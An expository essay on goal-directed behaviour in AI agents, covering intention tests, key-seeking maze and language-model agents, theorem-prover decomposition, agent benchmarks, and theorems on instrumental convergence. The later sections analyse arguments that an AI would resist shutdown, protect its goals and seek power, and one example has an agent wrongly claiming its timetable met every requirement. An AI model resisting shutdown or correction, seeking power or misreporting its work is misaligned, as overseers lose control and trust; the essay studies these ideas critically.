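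The post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* quotes a standard reinforcement learning textbook that describes habits as "controlled by antecedent stimuli" and goal-directed behaviour as controlled by its consequences. The textbook compares habits to agents that learn only from direct experience, and goal-directed behaviour to agents that also build a model of their surroundings. The key-collecting agent had no such model, but its behaviour wasn't a simple habit either, because it could find keys in unfamiliar mazes. However, it collected keys even when it didn't need them. A reply to the post similarly points out that AlphaStar, which learned to play a strategy game without a model, still seems fairly goal-directed, and suggests that the difference is one of degree.

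*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea to define intention. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were sure to burn anyway.

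Sometimes an agent acts for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. For example, Alice gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her taxes. The full definition therefore allows a set of outcomes, as long as no smaller set would be enough. This condition excludes the newsletter the charity sends her, because she would give without it.

The definition depends on what the agent believes and values, which is hard to observe in a machine. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which the agent intended an outcome if it acts differently once the environment is changed to guarantee that outcome. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always finds the best policy after such a change and switches policies only when it gains by switching.

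This test can show that a key was the agent's reason for a detour, but not whether the agent valued the key as a means or as an end, because an agent that starts with a key has no reason for the detour either way. To distinguish the two, the experimenter has to change something further along the chain. The table shows whether an agent would detour to fetch a key in each case.

| Change | Agent values a key for opening the door | Agent values having a key for its own sake |
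| --- | --- | --- |
| It starts with a key | No | No |
| The door is already open | No | Yes |
| Getting past the door is no longer worth anything | No | Yes |

Reward devaluation, as in the last row, makes the end worthless, whereas experiments with spare keys make the means useless without changing the value of the end.

The results can be hard to interpret if the change also affects something else. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 translated a French text with instructions for making an explosive. When the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive, GPT-4 refused. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, since it stopped helping once the user claimed to know. But the added sentence also named the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that this may have made the text's subject clear to the model, or shifted the balance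 between being helpful and avoiding harm.

### A language model and a useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried removing the door. Their agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025 and that is small by 2026 standards. It received a text map of a grid, with letters for the key, the door, the goal and its own position, and chose one move at a time. Its instructions were to reach the goal in as few steps as possible.

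The researchers ran the model about 100 times on each kind of grid:

| Grid | Took the key (%) | Reached the goal (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A locked door blocks the way to the goal | 100 | 100 |
| The same kind of grid without a door | 17 | 98.9 |
| Two equally short paths, with a useless key on one | 67.3 | 71.4 |
| The same two paths without a key | – | 75.5 |

The language model stopped fetching the key in 83 percent of runs when there was no door, so by Ward and colleagues' test, it mostly fetched the key in order to open the door. Langosco and colleagues' agent, by contrast, routinely collected keys it couldn't use. But even in the grid without a door, 75 percent of the language model's non-optimal moves took it closer to the key.

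That figure applies only to the model's non-optimal moves, which made up about 3 percent of the total. If each run took ten moves, 100 runs would contain about 28 non-optimal moves, 21 of them toward the key. Some of those 21 would be toward the key by chance, especially if it lay in a different direction from the goal.

The grid with two paths gives stronger evidence of a preference. If the key made no difference and the model had no other reason to favour either path, it should have picked up the key in about half of the runs. It did so in 67.3 percent, which is further from half than chance would usually produce in 100 runs. But this preference isn't clearly a mistake. The two paths were equally short, so picking up the key added no steps, and a cautious agent might well take it in case it proved useful. The model reached the goal less often when there was a key, but only by about four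 runs in 100, which could easily be chance.

### A value or a misreading

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress, as in many video games, and that the instructions don't always override this association. The instructions may also have contributed to the problem. For these grids, the researchers explain in the prompt how keys and doors work, stress that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door, and tell it at every move whether it is carrying a key. The model could have misread this as an instruction to fetch the key, especially since its reasoning effort was set to low.

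If so, the model misunderstood the task and doesn't value keys. To help settle this, the researchers could change the prompt by leaving out the explanation of keys, replacing the letter K with a meaningless symbol, or stating that the key opens nothing. If the detours stopped once the model knew the key was useless, that would suggest a misreading. There would be a stronger case for calling the attraction a value if the model could explain that the key was useless and still went to get it.

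Probing the model's internal map could also help. Arghal and colleagues did this, though only on plain grids without keys or doors. A small neural network used as a probe identified about 70 percent of the squares correctly. On average, it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was worse at finding walls. On 11 by 11 grids, it got 75.7 percent of the squares right, compared with 39.1 percent for a linear probe. The model therefore seems to store its map in a more complicated form than the Sokoban network's arrows, unless the neural network probe was working out part of the map itself.

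The probe's map helps explain some of the model's mistakes. Averaged over grid sizes, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this map. In those cases, the model may have been heading for the goal with a poor idea of where things were. But the real grid predicted the model's moves better overall. About 87 percent were optimal on the real grid, compared with 82.5 percent on the probe's map, so the map is only a rough guide to what the model represents.

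The researchers also found traces of a plan. A probe predicted the model's next move 41.5 percent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 percent of the time afterwards. But it predicted the next five moves exactly in 7.3 percent of cases before reasoning, compared with about 0.1 percent for random guessing, and less often afterwards.

Changing what the model represents proved harder than reading it. The researchers copied in internal numbers from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Copying them in one layer at a time didn't change the model's move in any of 456 attempts, while copying them in every layer at once always changed it. In the Sokoban studies, editing one layer could redirect an agent, but nobody has yet shown that the numbers the probes read control this model's moves.

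The same methods would be more informative on the grid without a door. If the model's map wrongly included a door, a detour for the key would be sensible given that mistake. If the map was accurate and the model still went for the key, its factual beliefs would not explain the detour.

### Whether means and ends are different kinds of goal

It is hard to say whether the agent in the maze valued keys as a means or as an end. Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* treats the two as separate types, with terminal values belonging to the utility function and instrumental values to beliefs. He warns against assuming that an agent that usually seeks B because it leads to C must keep seeking B when B no longer leads to C. His example is that people open car doors to get into the car, but don't stand there opening them all day for fear of being stuck outside.

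The agent in the maze does something similar. Its network is a large set of weights that turn a picture of the maze into a move. The usefulness of keys is somewhere in those weights, mixed up with everything else, and nobody designed the network to keep a utility function separate from beliefs. Yudkowsky's types describe an ideal decision-maker, and he says the human brain doesn't keep them clearly apart. People probably don't remember how they acquired most of their values. They have to work it out by asking whether they would still do something in different circumstances, which amounts to imagining the maze without the door.

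A more radical view is that the distinction between values and subgoals is confused. An agent starts with a few values and develops strategies for serving them. The strategies that work become fixed, and the agent builds others on top of them, until the old ones are as hard to give up as the original values. Similarly, the genes for chlorophyll hardly ever change in plants because so much else depends on them. Treating them as the cargo that all the other genes exist to pass on would predict fairly well how the others evolve, but they have no special status. Selection could replace them if a replacement didn't break everything else. On this view, it is more useful to ask which goals can override which others, and how hard each one is to replace.

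There are good objections to the idea that people come to value means for their own sake. Many people work for decades at jobs they never come to love, and love other things the first time they try them. Someone who eats spinach only for their health will stop if they learn that it isn't healthy, while someone who likes the taste has a reason to eat it either way. Even if people do tend to start valuing means as ends, this may be bad for the original end. For example, the founders of a small research charity that grew into a profit-seeking company might have prevented the change if they could.

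It is also unclear whether a subgoal hardened in the maze agent. If one did, the agent must once have sought keys only when there were chests left to open, and later stopped checking for chests. It seems more likely that it never checked, because training never rewarded it for doing so. Researchers could find out by saving copies of the network throughout training and testing each one in mazes with spare keys.

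Another proposal places subgoals on a scale according to how closely the goal they serve manages them. Suppose someone wants caffeine and decides to get coffee, but the machine is broken, so they make tea. The subgoal of getting coffee should end there, and not send them across town to a café. A closely managed subgoal works within limits and can be changed or ended by the goal above it, while an unmanaged one continues regardless. The language model manages its pursuit of keys fairly well, since it usually drops the key when there is no door, while the maze agent hardly manages it at all. The scale describes partial failures better than a choice between two categories, but it doesn't explain what normally stops the pursuit or why that sometimes fails.

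Goals may manage one another without an overall agent at the top, as a reader's comment on *managed vs unmanaged agency* suggests. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent is a messy example. One part of its network chose the moves, and another estimated how good each situation was. These estimates were highest when the agent was at the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The estimates fell once it had passed the wall, but this didn't stop it, because in this kind of agent the estimates guide the choice of moves only during training.

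## Language-model agents that write down their subgoals

Many language-model agents write their subgoals down as text, so people and programs can read them, check them and see which ones the agent abandons. The maze agent's goal was encoded in its weights, so researchers had to run experiments to find out what it was pursuing. The clearest examples of written subgoals come from formal theorem proving. The agent's goal is to prove a theorem, and its subgoals are lemmas, smaller statements that help to prove it. The agent writes both in a language such as Lean, whose checking program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Lean therefore rejects mistakes that are written well enough that they could fool a model trained to score reasoning steps.

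### Splitting a theorem and putting it back together

In a problem from a 2002 American school competition, n is a positive whole number, and 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n is also a whole number. The task is to prove that n = 42. A large prover from the Chinese company DeepSeek failed to do this in more than 8,000 attempts. Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Hilbert*, describe a system that succeeded by splitting the theorem into lemmas:

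1. The sum equals (41n + 42) ÷ 42n.
2. 42n divides 41n + 42 exactly.
3. If 41n + 42 = k × 42n for some whole number k, then k = 1.

The first lemma is arithmetic, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 = 41/42. The second holds because the sum is a whole number. For the third, k can't be 0, because 41n + 42 is positive. It can't be 2 or more, because 84n is larger than 41n + 42 for every positive n (for n = 1, the numbers are 84 and 83). With k = 1, the equation becomes 41n + 42 = 42n, so n = 42. Hilbert also wrote a harmless fourth lemma that only restated the third.

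The system combines a "prover", a model trained to write Lean, with a "reasoner", a general model that is better at mathematics in ordinary language. It works as follows:

1. The prover makes four attempts at the whole theorem.
2. If they all fail, the reasoner looks up useful results in Lean's library, writes an informal proof and turns it into a Lean sketch. Each lemma in the sketch has the placeholder "sorry" instead of a proof.
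3. Lean checks that the lemmas, taken as given, imply the theorem.
4. The prover makes four attempts at each lemma, and the reasoner tries to write short proofs of any that remain.
5. The system splits the lemmas it still can't prove into smaller ones, to a depth of up to five levels, and finally joins all the proofs together.

Step 3 guarantees that the lemmas would be enough, but not that they are true. For example, Lean rounds down when it divides whole numbers, so 1/2 counts as 0 unless the sketch specifies that the numbers are fractions. If the first lemma left this out, for n = 42 it would reduce to 0 = 1. Lean would still accept the lemma in the sketch, because the placeholder stands in for any proof.

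When the prover fails on a lemma, Hilbert has the reasoner check whether the lemma is true and correctly stated. If it isn't, the reasoner rewrites that part of the sketch. Varambally and colleagues run the prover first because it takes less compute and because a valid proof shows that the lemma is true. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) divides the work more strictly. One agent may edit only the plan, another only the Lean code, and a third only answers true-or-false questions, beginning with whether the failed statement is correct.

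A lemma can also be true but useless. The agent in *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids wasting effort on such lemmas by first proving the main theorem with all the lemmas as assumptions. It then proves only the lemmas that this proof used.

### Results with and without decomposition

Varambally and colleagues tested Hilbert on miniF2F, a standard set of 244 school-level problems. The prover alone solved about 75 percent of them, while Hilbert solved 98.7 percent when it could split theorems up to three levels deep. But the prover had only four attempts at each problem, and with 8,192 it solved 92.2 percent. The best version of Hilbert solved 99.2 percent. The remaining 7-point gain comes from both decomposition and the addition of a second, stronger model.

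*TCSAlgBench* (2026) gives a fairer comparison, on 398 research-level problems in theoretical computer science. GPT-5.5 had the same number of calls with and without decomposition. One round of decomposition raised the share of problems it proved in a single run from 15.1 to 18.3 percent, or about 13 more problems. Over five runs, decomposition raised the share it proved at least once from 21.1 to 23.4 percent. These gains are much smaller than Hilbert's, perhaps partly because a strong model can already plan a proof without a separate step for it.

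Decomposition can also help to train a prover. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, had a general model write proof sketches and a small prover fill in the lemmas. They kept the problems that the small prover could solve lemma by lemma but not whole. Each gave them a training example with both a written plan and a complete proof. They then trained the model further by rewarding it for valid proofs.

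During this training, the model's proofs often didn't follow the lemmas in its plan. So the subgoals an agent writes down may have little to do with what it does next. Ren and colleagues responded by penalizing proofs that left out planned lemmas, which made the model more accurate, especially on theorems that needed many steps.

They tested two sizes of the model, with and without written reasoning before the proof. The second test in the table, PutnamBench, consists of problems from an American university competition.

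| Test | Model size (parameters) | Proof only | Reasoning first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| miniF2F, 8,192 attempts | 7 billion | 75.0% | 82.0% |
| miniF2F, 8,192 attempts | 671 billion | 78.3% | 88.9% |
| PutnamBench, 1,024 attempts | 7 billion | 23 of 658 | 11 of 658 |
| PutnamBench, 1,024 attempts | 671 billion | 16 of 658 | 49 of 658 |

Writing out the reasoning helped in three of the four cases, but it also made the output about ten times as long, so some of the benefit may come from the extra computation. It did not help the small model on PutnamBench. Without written reasoning, that model solved 13 problems that the large model never solved, often with a technique for the sizes of finite sets that did not appear in the large model's proofs.

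How much decomposition helps depends heavily on who chooses the lemmas. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reasoner and one attempt per problem, Hilbert solved 55.9 percent of PutnamBench. With the weaker gpt-oss-120b and the same prover, it solved 13.3 percent, about the same as the prover had managed on its own when it could correct its mistakes. Varambally and colleagues recorded the stage at which each failed attempt ended:

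| Stage | gpt-oss-120b (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing a usable sketch | 87.0 | 27.2 |
| Assembling the proof from the lemmas | 11.9 | 27.9 |
| Proving the lemmas | 1.1 | 44.8 |

The weaker model rarely got as far as having lemmas to prove. The stronger one usually produced a workable plan. When it failed, it was most often because it couldn't prove part of the plan.

### When to give up on a lemma

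A lemma that resists proof may be false, too hard, or one attempt away from success. Many systems allow every lemma the same number of attempts, which wastes money on hopeless ones. Rögnvaldsson and colleagues instead calculate the value of one more attempt:

value = estimated chance of success − λ × estimated cost

The value of another attempt is its estimated chance of success minus λ times its cost, where λ sets how much the user minds the cost. If the value is positive, the agent tries again. Otherwise it discards the whole decomposition and writes a new one. Suppose λ times the cost is 0.10. A lemma with a 15 percent chance of success is worth another attempt, since 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05. If repeated failures lower the estimate to 6 percent, the value falls to −0.04 and the agent writes a new decomposition.

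The estimated cost is the average cost of earlier attempts. A simple statistical model estimates the chance of success from the number of failures so far, how similar the failed proofs are, and how varied Lean's error messages are. For example, an agent that keeps getting the same error is probably stuck. The rule cut costs by an average of 28.2 percent compared with making a fixed number of attempts, without reducing performance. The test used 85 PutnamBench problems that a larger version of the prover had already solved, so it doesn't show how well the rule would work on theorems the prover can't prove.

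An agent can also make each retry more useful by building on the last one. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) describes a competition problem that the system failed to prove in ten independent attempts. It proved the problem in five rounds when it revised each attempt using feedback from the previous one. This is only one problem, but the result is consistent with the general advantage of agents that compare their results with their goal.

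### Provers in late 2026

Provers have improved so quickly that older benchmarks no longer distinguish the best ones. The PutnamBench leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) shows that by January 2026 Aleph Prover had solved 668 of the 672 problems, compared with 47 for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Aleph solved only 500 when its spending limit was $100 per problem instead of $1,400. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* page reports that by August Aleph had solved all 672, with proofs that averaged about 18 lemmas and $74 and cost at most $1,469.

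*LEAP* (2026) reports that two models writing whole proofs directly solved none of the twelve problems in the 2025 Putnam competition, even with 128 attempts each. Hilbert solved four, and LEAP and two other systems solved all twelve. *Goedel-Architect* (2026), which plans a "blueprint" of lemmas and revises it as it goes, solved eleven of the twelve, but only three of the six problems in the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after its models' training data ended. Systems still have room to improve on harder tests such as lean-eval, Lean's own benchmark, which collects results that usually have a known informal proof but are difficult to formalize. Axiom Prover leads its leaderboard with 264 solved.

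Some provers now work on new research. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model. Of the 121 problems in theoretical computer science, 22 had no complete Lean proof. In *Turing Agent*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that their system completed proofs for three of these. The hardest concerns random logical formulas, where conditions are added at random until no assignment of true and false satisfies them all. The theorem limits how much the number of conditions needed varies between trials. The system proved 108 auxiliary claims on the way.

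Turing Agent uses the same Lean check as Hilbert before it starts proving lemmas, and can then work on independent lemmas in parallel. The check doesn't prevent all wasted effort. In a second problem, about random networks, the system proved some lemmas that the final proof never used. In a third, it planned eight subgoals, then found that a theorem already in the project's library covered them all. It dropped the plan and used the existing theorem, even though this required some awkward conversion work.

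An elaborate system for breaking up proofs isn't always an advantage. When both agents used the same DeepSeek model, Turing Agent proved 82.7 percent of 248 research-level theorems, and Claude Code, a general coding agent, proved 86.7 percent. With a different model, Turing Agent was ahead by 2.4 percentage points. A capable model may break up a proof well enough without such a system.

Even a perfect proof checker can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues had Turing Agent translate 143 theorems from recent papers into Lean, without proving them. Its best version produced a statement that Lean could read 99.3 percent of the time, but another language model judged that only 61.5 percent of its translations kept the original meaning. A prover that starts from a wrong translation can prove every lemma without proving the intended theorem.

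### The goal loop in office work

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. An agent that reviews a company's software subscriptions has to decide for itself what the subgoals are and whether it has achieved them. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, describe such work as a "goal loop":

1. The agent forms a goal from its task and what it knows so far.
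2. It acts, or looks something up.
3. It updates its picture of the situation with the result.
4. It compares this picture with the goal. If it has met the goal, it returns to the larger task. If not, it uses what it has learned to choose its next action.

A goal too large for a single action becomes several smaller goals, each with its own loop. In one office task, Ritchie and colleagues counted 53 loops nested up to ten levels deep. The description resembles the General Problem Solver's cycle of comparing and acting, but the researchers use it to interpret behaviour, without assuming that the model stores a list of goals.

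They identify four ways a loop can fail, any of which could affect the subscription review. The agent may form the wrong subgoal, such as converting every contract to a monthly cost, which hides that an annual contract renews next week. It may lose information by comparing only human logins, which makes a tool used mainly by automated accounts look idle. A subgoal may also displace a larger goal, as when the agent saves money by cancelling a cheap tool that another tool needs. Finally, the agent may check the wrong thing, such as whether a list of spending matches the finance workbook, when the list can match and still omit subscriptions that employees paid for with their own cards.

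In August 2026, Ritchie and colleagues reported an experiment on whether training could strengthen these skills. They trained Qwen3.5-122B, a 122-billion-parameter model, on 363 long office tasks, none of which involved software engineering. The model first learned from 3,000 successful examples from another model, then practised the tasks itself. Its reward was the share of a task's requirements it had met by the end, with no separate reward for each step.

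| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 office tasks held back from training | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 22.2 | 31.8 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling functions correctly) | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing real software) | 20.5 | 26.3 |

The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is the most interesting, because office tasks are unlikely to have taught the model much about particular software projects. The model also ran a formal test in 73.3 percent of runs, up from 37.5 percent, and more often kept editing after a test had passed. It reread less of what it had already seen and added about 112 lines on average, down from about 416.

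Ritchie and colleagues also compared runs in which the original model failed and the trained one succeeded. In one task, the original model had to calculate how often clicks on a homepage led to visits to a store. It divided clicks by visits instead of visits by clicks, got rates above 100 percent, noted that this was strange and carried on. In another, it correctly excluded a first-year course from a student's timetable, then put the course back while fixing an overloaded semester and claimed that every course met the requirements. The model could easily have corrected both mistakes by comparing its result with the larger goal.

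These examples make the explanation plausible but don't establish it. The researchers chose them from tasks where training had helped, so they can't show how common each kind of failure is. The study covers one model and one training run, and doesn't compare the result with an equal amount of training on software. The model might instead have become more persistent, become better at using tools, or learned good habits from the other model's examples.

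### Where computer-using agents lose the thread

Judging an agent only by its final result hides how far it got. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore grades agents step by step on 305 computer tasks. These contain 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, which the agent has to complete in order. Another model proposed the subgoals, and people checked and corrected them. The agents see only the overall task, so the benchmark measures whether they reach the right intermediate states, not whether they write good plans.

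People labelled every step of a sample run of each task, and Wang and colleagues used these labels to test language models as judges. The best judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, was 94.1 percent accurate at judging whether the agent had completed a subgoal, close to a second human's 95.6 percent. It was much worse at recognizing impossible subgoals, such as choosing a menu option that doesn't exist.

Agents with similar scores on OSWorld, an older benchmark where most tasks have a single subgoal, can differ much more on the longer tasks in OSWorld-Pro. Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4 percent on OSWorld and Minimax M3 scored 75.2 percent. On OSWorld-Pro, their scores were 75.7 and 28.9 percent.

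The table shows the share of tasks and feasible subgoals that five agents completed, and how many steps they spent on each kind of subgoal.

| Model | Tasks completed (%) | Subgoals completed (%) | Steps per completed subgoal | Steps per failed subgoal | Steps per impossible subgoal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7 | 86.7 | 6.7 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4 | 89.2 | 9.9 | 28.7 | 39.8 |
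| GPT-5.6-Sol | 74.8 | 93.1 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 17.8 |
| Minimax M3 | 28.9 | 52.5 | 21.2 | 64.3 | 80.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 10.2 | 29.0 | 5.5 | 9.9 | 12.5 |

Claude Opus 4.8 completed more tasks than GPT-5.6-Sol but fewer subgoals. Opus 4.8 missed 13.3 percent of subgoals, all of them in the 22.3 percent of tasks it failed. If tasks have roughly equal numbers of subgoals, it missed about 60 percent of the subgoals in a typical failed task, since 13.3 ÷ 22.3 is about 0.6. The same calculation for GPT-5.6-Sol gives 27 percent. When Opus 4.8 fails a task, it probably tends to get stuck early and miss the remaining subgoals, while GPT-5.6-Sol more often completes most of them.

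Giving up quickly doesn't distinguish strong agents from weak ones. Qwen 3.6 27B abandoned impossible subgoals about as fast as Opus 4.8, but it also abandoned feasible ones and completed only a tenth of the tasks. Sonnet 5 spent more than three times as many steps on impossible subgoals as Opus 4.8, yet completed almost as many tasks. Its persistence mostly added time and expense. An agent needs to recognize which subgoals are hopeless, and even the best judge had difficulty doing this with access to the whole run.

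The larger difference is in carrying out subgoals and noticing failed actions. Only 39.0 percent of Minimax M3's clicks made progress, compared with 92.5 percent for Opus 4.8. In one case, Minimax M3 tried to close a window but repeatedly missed the button. Its subgoal was sensible, so a better plan would not have helped. Strong agents also spend time on irrelevant actions, though they may recover. Claude Opus 5 once did so for 59 steps and still completed every subgoal.

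## Agents with different ends and the same subgoals

A convergent subgoal is one that serves a wide range of terminal values. Money, electricity and spare time help with almost any project, whereas a lemma about whole numbers may help with only a handful of theorems. If convergent subgoals exist, people can predict some of what a capable agent will do without knowing what it ultimately wants.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument about advanced AI in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in 2012. They proposed that almost any such agent would have reason to stay in existence, gather resources, improve its own thinking and keep its goals from changing. Suppose an AI's only terminal value is an accurate count of the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. It doesn't value its own survival, but the counting stops if someone switches it off. More robots would speed up the count,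 and better reasoning would reduce the errors. If someone changed its goal to calculating digits of pi, it would stop counting, so the change would be a loss by the standard of its present goal.

The argument for survival applies only if the agent's goal extends into the future and the agent could still help achieve it. Bostrom notes that software can copy itself, so a program may have little reason to preserve one copy if others with the same goal carry on. He therefore regards stable goals as more basic than survival. He also avoids Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests an urge. Most people, for example, file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals, not because they feel an urge to file them.

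### Counting final states

Suppose an agent has to go left or right. Going left leads to a final state, A. Going right leads to a junction where the agent can choose between three final states, B, C and D. The agent stays in its final state forever, so only the value of that state matters. If we know nothing about what the agent values, we might assign values to the four states independently and at random. Each state is then equally likely to be the best, so there is a three in four chance that the best one is on the right.

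Any four different values, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. In 6 of these, A has the highest value, so the agent goes left. In each of those 6, swapping A's value with that of B, C or D makes that other state the best and sends the agent right. Each assignment that favours going left therefore has three counterparts that favour going right, so 6 assignments favour left and 18 favour right.

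Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, used this kind of swapping to prove a general theorem. They define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, being at A is worth 0.5 on average, while being at the junction is worth 0.75, the average of the best of three. The theorem compares two states, s and s′, using a record for each policy of how much time an agent starting there would spend in every state, with later time discounted. If, after some states swap names, every record for s′ is also a record for s, then s has at least as much power as s′ for most reward functions. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that this holds at any discount rate. It also describes a related result, that an optimal agent tends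 to enter the larger of two regions if it can't otherwise reach either.

Now suppose A is the state of being switched off, and the agent can reach the states on the right only while it is running. If there are 99 of those states instead of 3, 99 percent of the assignments favour staying on. Turner and colleagues prove that many environments where an agent can be shut down or destroyed have the necessary symmetry. This gives precise support to the idea that survival is useful for most ends, without assuming that machines have anything like a human fear of death.

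But the result relies on strong assumptions. The environment is a Markov decision process, so what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The agent follows an optimal policy, and every rearrangement of a reward function counts equally. The result also depends on how the world is divided into states. If the description lumped B, C and D together as "still running", each side would have one state and there would be no tendency to go right.

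The theorem is also about reward functions in general, whereas a trained agent has a particular history. Its designers don't choose a reward function at random, and if they reward it for reaching A, its best policy is to go left however many states lie to the right. Training often produces policies that are far from optimal, as it did with the agent that hoarded keys. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), therefore treats optimal and learned policies separately, and extends the theory to learned ones in a later chapter. It makes no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI might become plausible.

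### Random desires

Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. An AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop advanced technology first, because that would delay the milk.

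One reply is that a superintelligent agent could gather resources so easily that doing so would nearly always be worthwhile. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the drawbacks small already assumes something about its desires. The milk AI, for instance, counts every minute spent as a drawback. This answer seems right about minutes, but a more capable agent would also need fewer of them, so the reply is still somewhat persuasive.

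To see what follows from rationality alone, Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent with random desires. He assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to appeal to her, that she is as likely to value an outcome a given amount above the average as the same amount below it, and that her desires for different outcomes are independent. If she makes a single decision between two options, each is then equally likely to be the better one. This is because reflecting every value around the average turns any set of desires that favours the first option into an equally likely set that favours the second by the same amount.

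This is consistent with the three-in-four result, which depends on the agent being able to choose among B, C and D after going right. If chance picks the final state instead, going right is worth the average of the three values rather than the highest, and the odds return to 50:50.

When a single decision has three or more options, a bias toward options with a guaranteed outcome appears even without later choices. A guaranteed option has the value of its outcome, which may be very high or very low, while an option with several possible outcomes has their average value, which is usually closer to the middle. Suppose Sia can either bring about one outcome for certain or choose between two separate coin flips, each with two outcomes of its own. If her desires follow a bell curve, the guaranteed option is the best for her about 37 percent of the time, and each coin flip about 32 percent. The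 guaranteed option is also the worst about 37 percent of the time.

Gallow finds two further biases, towards keeping one's present desires and towards acts that leave more choices for later. He doesn't find a bias towards survival or gathering resources as such. If Sia improves her own mind, that might leave more to chance, since she can't tell in advance what she would choose afterwards. If she is very disruptive, her survival might leave more to chance than her death.

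The biases also don't determine what Sia will do. Gallow proves that in a single decision with n options, the probability that she chooses any given one is at least 1 ÷ 2^(n−1), if each outcome's description includes how she brought it about. With three options, each has at least a 25 percent chance, so none can have more than 50 percent. He concludes that convergence is at best weak evidence that superintelligent AI will cause a catastrophe.

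A critic objected that none of the decisions Gallow analyzes involves anything like acquiring resources, and that one-off decisions are irrelevant because the point of resources is to put an agent in a better position later. Gallow replied that he wanted to prove results about every possible decision, and that he began with the easy cases before extending them to sequences of choices. The critic is right that an agent has no use for money if it will never make another decision. But Gallow's results show that anyone who predicts that Sia will seek resources has to say something about the decisions she will face, not only that she is intelligent.

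### When nobody can rank the options

The word "power" can also be ambiguous. If it means the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, then it is useful by definition, but so is anything else an agent might use and can have for free, such as birthday candles. If it means having more options, it isn't always useful, because more options take longer to consider. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that convergence arguments also need to explain what it means for a resource to "promote" a goal.

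Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to determine how much of the claim about power is true. He represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in a finite set of outcomes. The agent maximizes expected utility and can assign any utilities to those outcomes. This setting is more general than those of earlier theorems, which assumed that the agent collects rewards over time or faces a particular kind of environment. Tarsney finds that power is a convergent subgoal under several definitions, but that no definition under which it is convergent can rank every set of options. In many situations, nobody can say which option gives more power without knowing something about the agent's ends.

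A small example shows how this can happen. There are four possible outcomes, A, B, C and D. A safe option gives A for certain. A risky option gives a half chance of full control, which lets the agent choose any of the four, and otherwise one of the four happens at random. Some agents care about getting one particular outcome, worth 1, and value the others at 0. For them, the risky option is worth

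0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625

The safe option is worth 1 if the outcome they want is A and 0 otherwise, so three-quarters of these agents take the risk. Other agents want only to avoid one particular outcome, worth 0, and value the rest at 1. For them, the risky option is worth

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875

In both groups, the outcome an agent cares about is equally likely to be any of the four. For agents that fear one outcome, the safe option is worth 1 unless that outcome is A, so three-quarters of them choose it. An observer who doesn't know which group an agent belongs to therefore can't predict whether it will try for control.

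If full control is guaranteed, the uncertainty disappears, and no agent can lose by taking control because it can still choose A. This fits Tarsney's conclusion that convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. For an ordinary agent choosing between more money and more free time, convergence may predict nothing. But worries about advanced AI mostly concern agents that might gain enormous power, so this limit is less reassuring than it seems.

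### Whether agents must keep their goals

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, raise a separate objection to the claim that agents will protect their goals. They argue that an agent can give up a goal without failing to take any means that its goals require. In their example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons the goal on Monday night, when nobody is offering her cake, and turns down a slice on Tuesday. By then she no longer has the goal, so refusing the cake doesn't conflict with anything she is trying to do.

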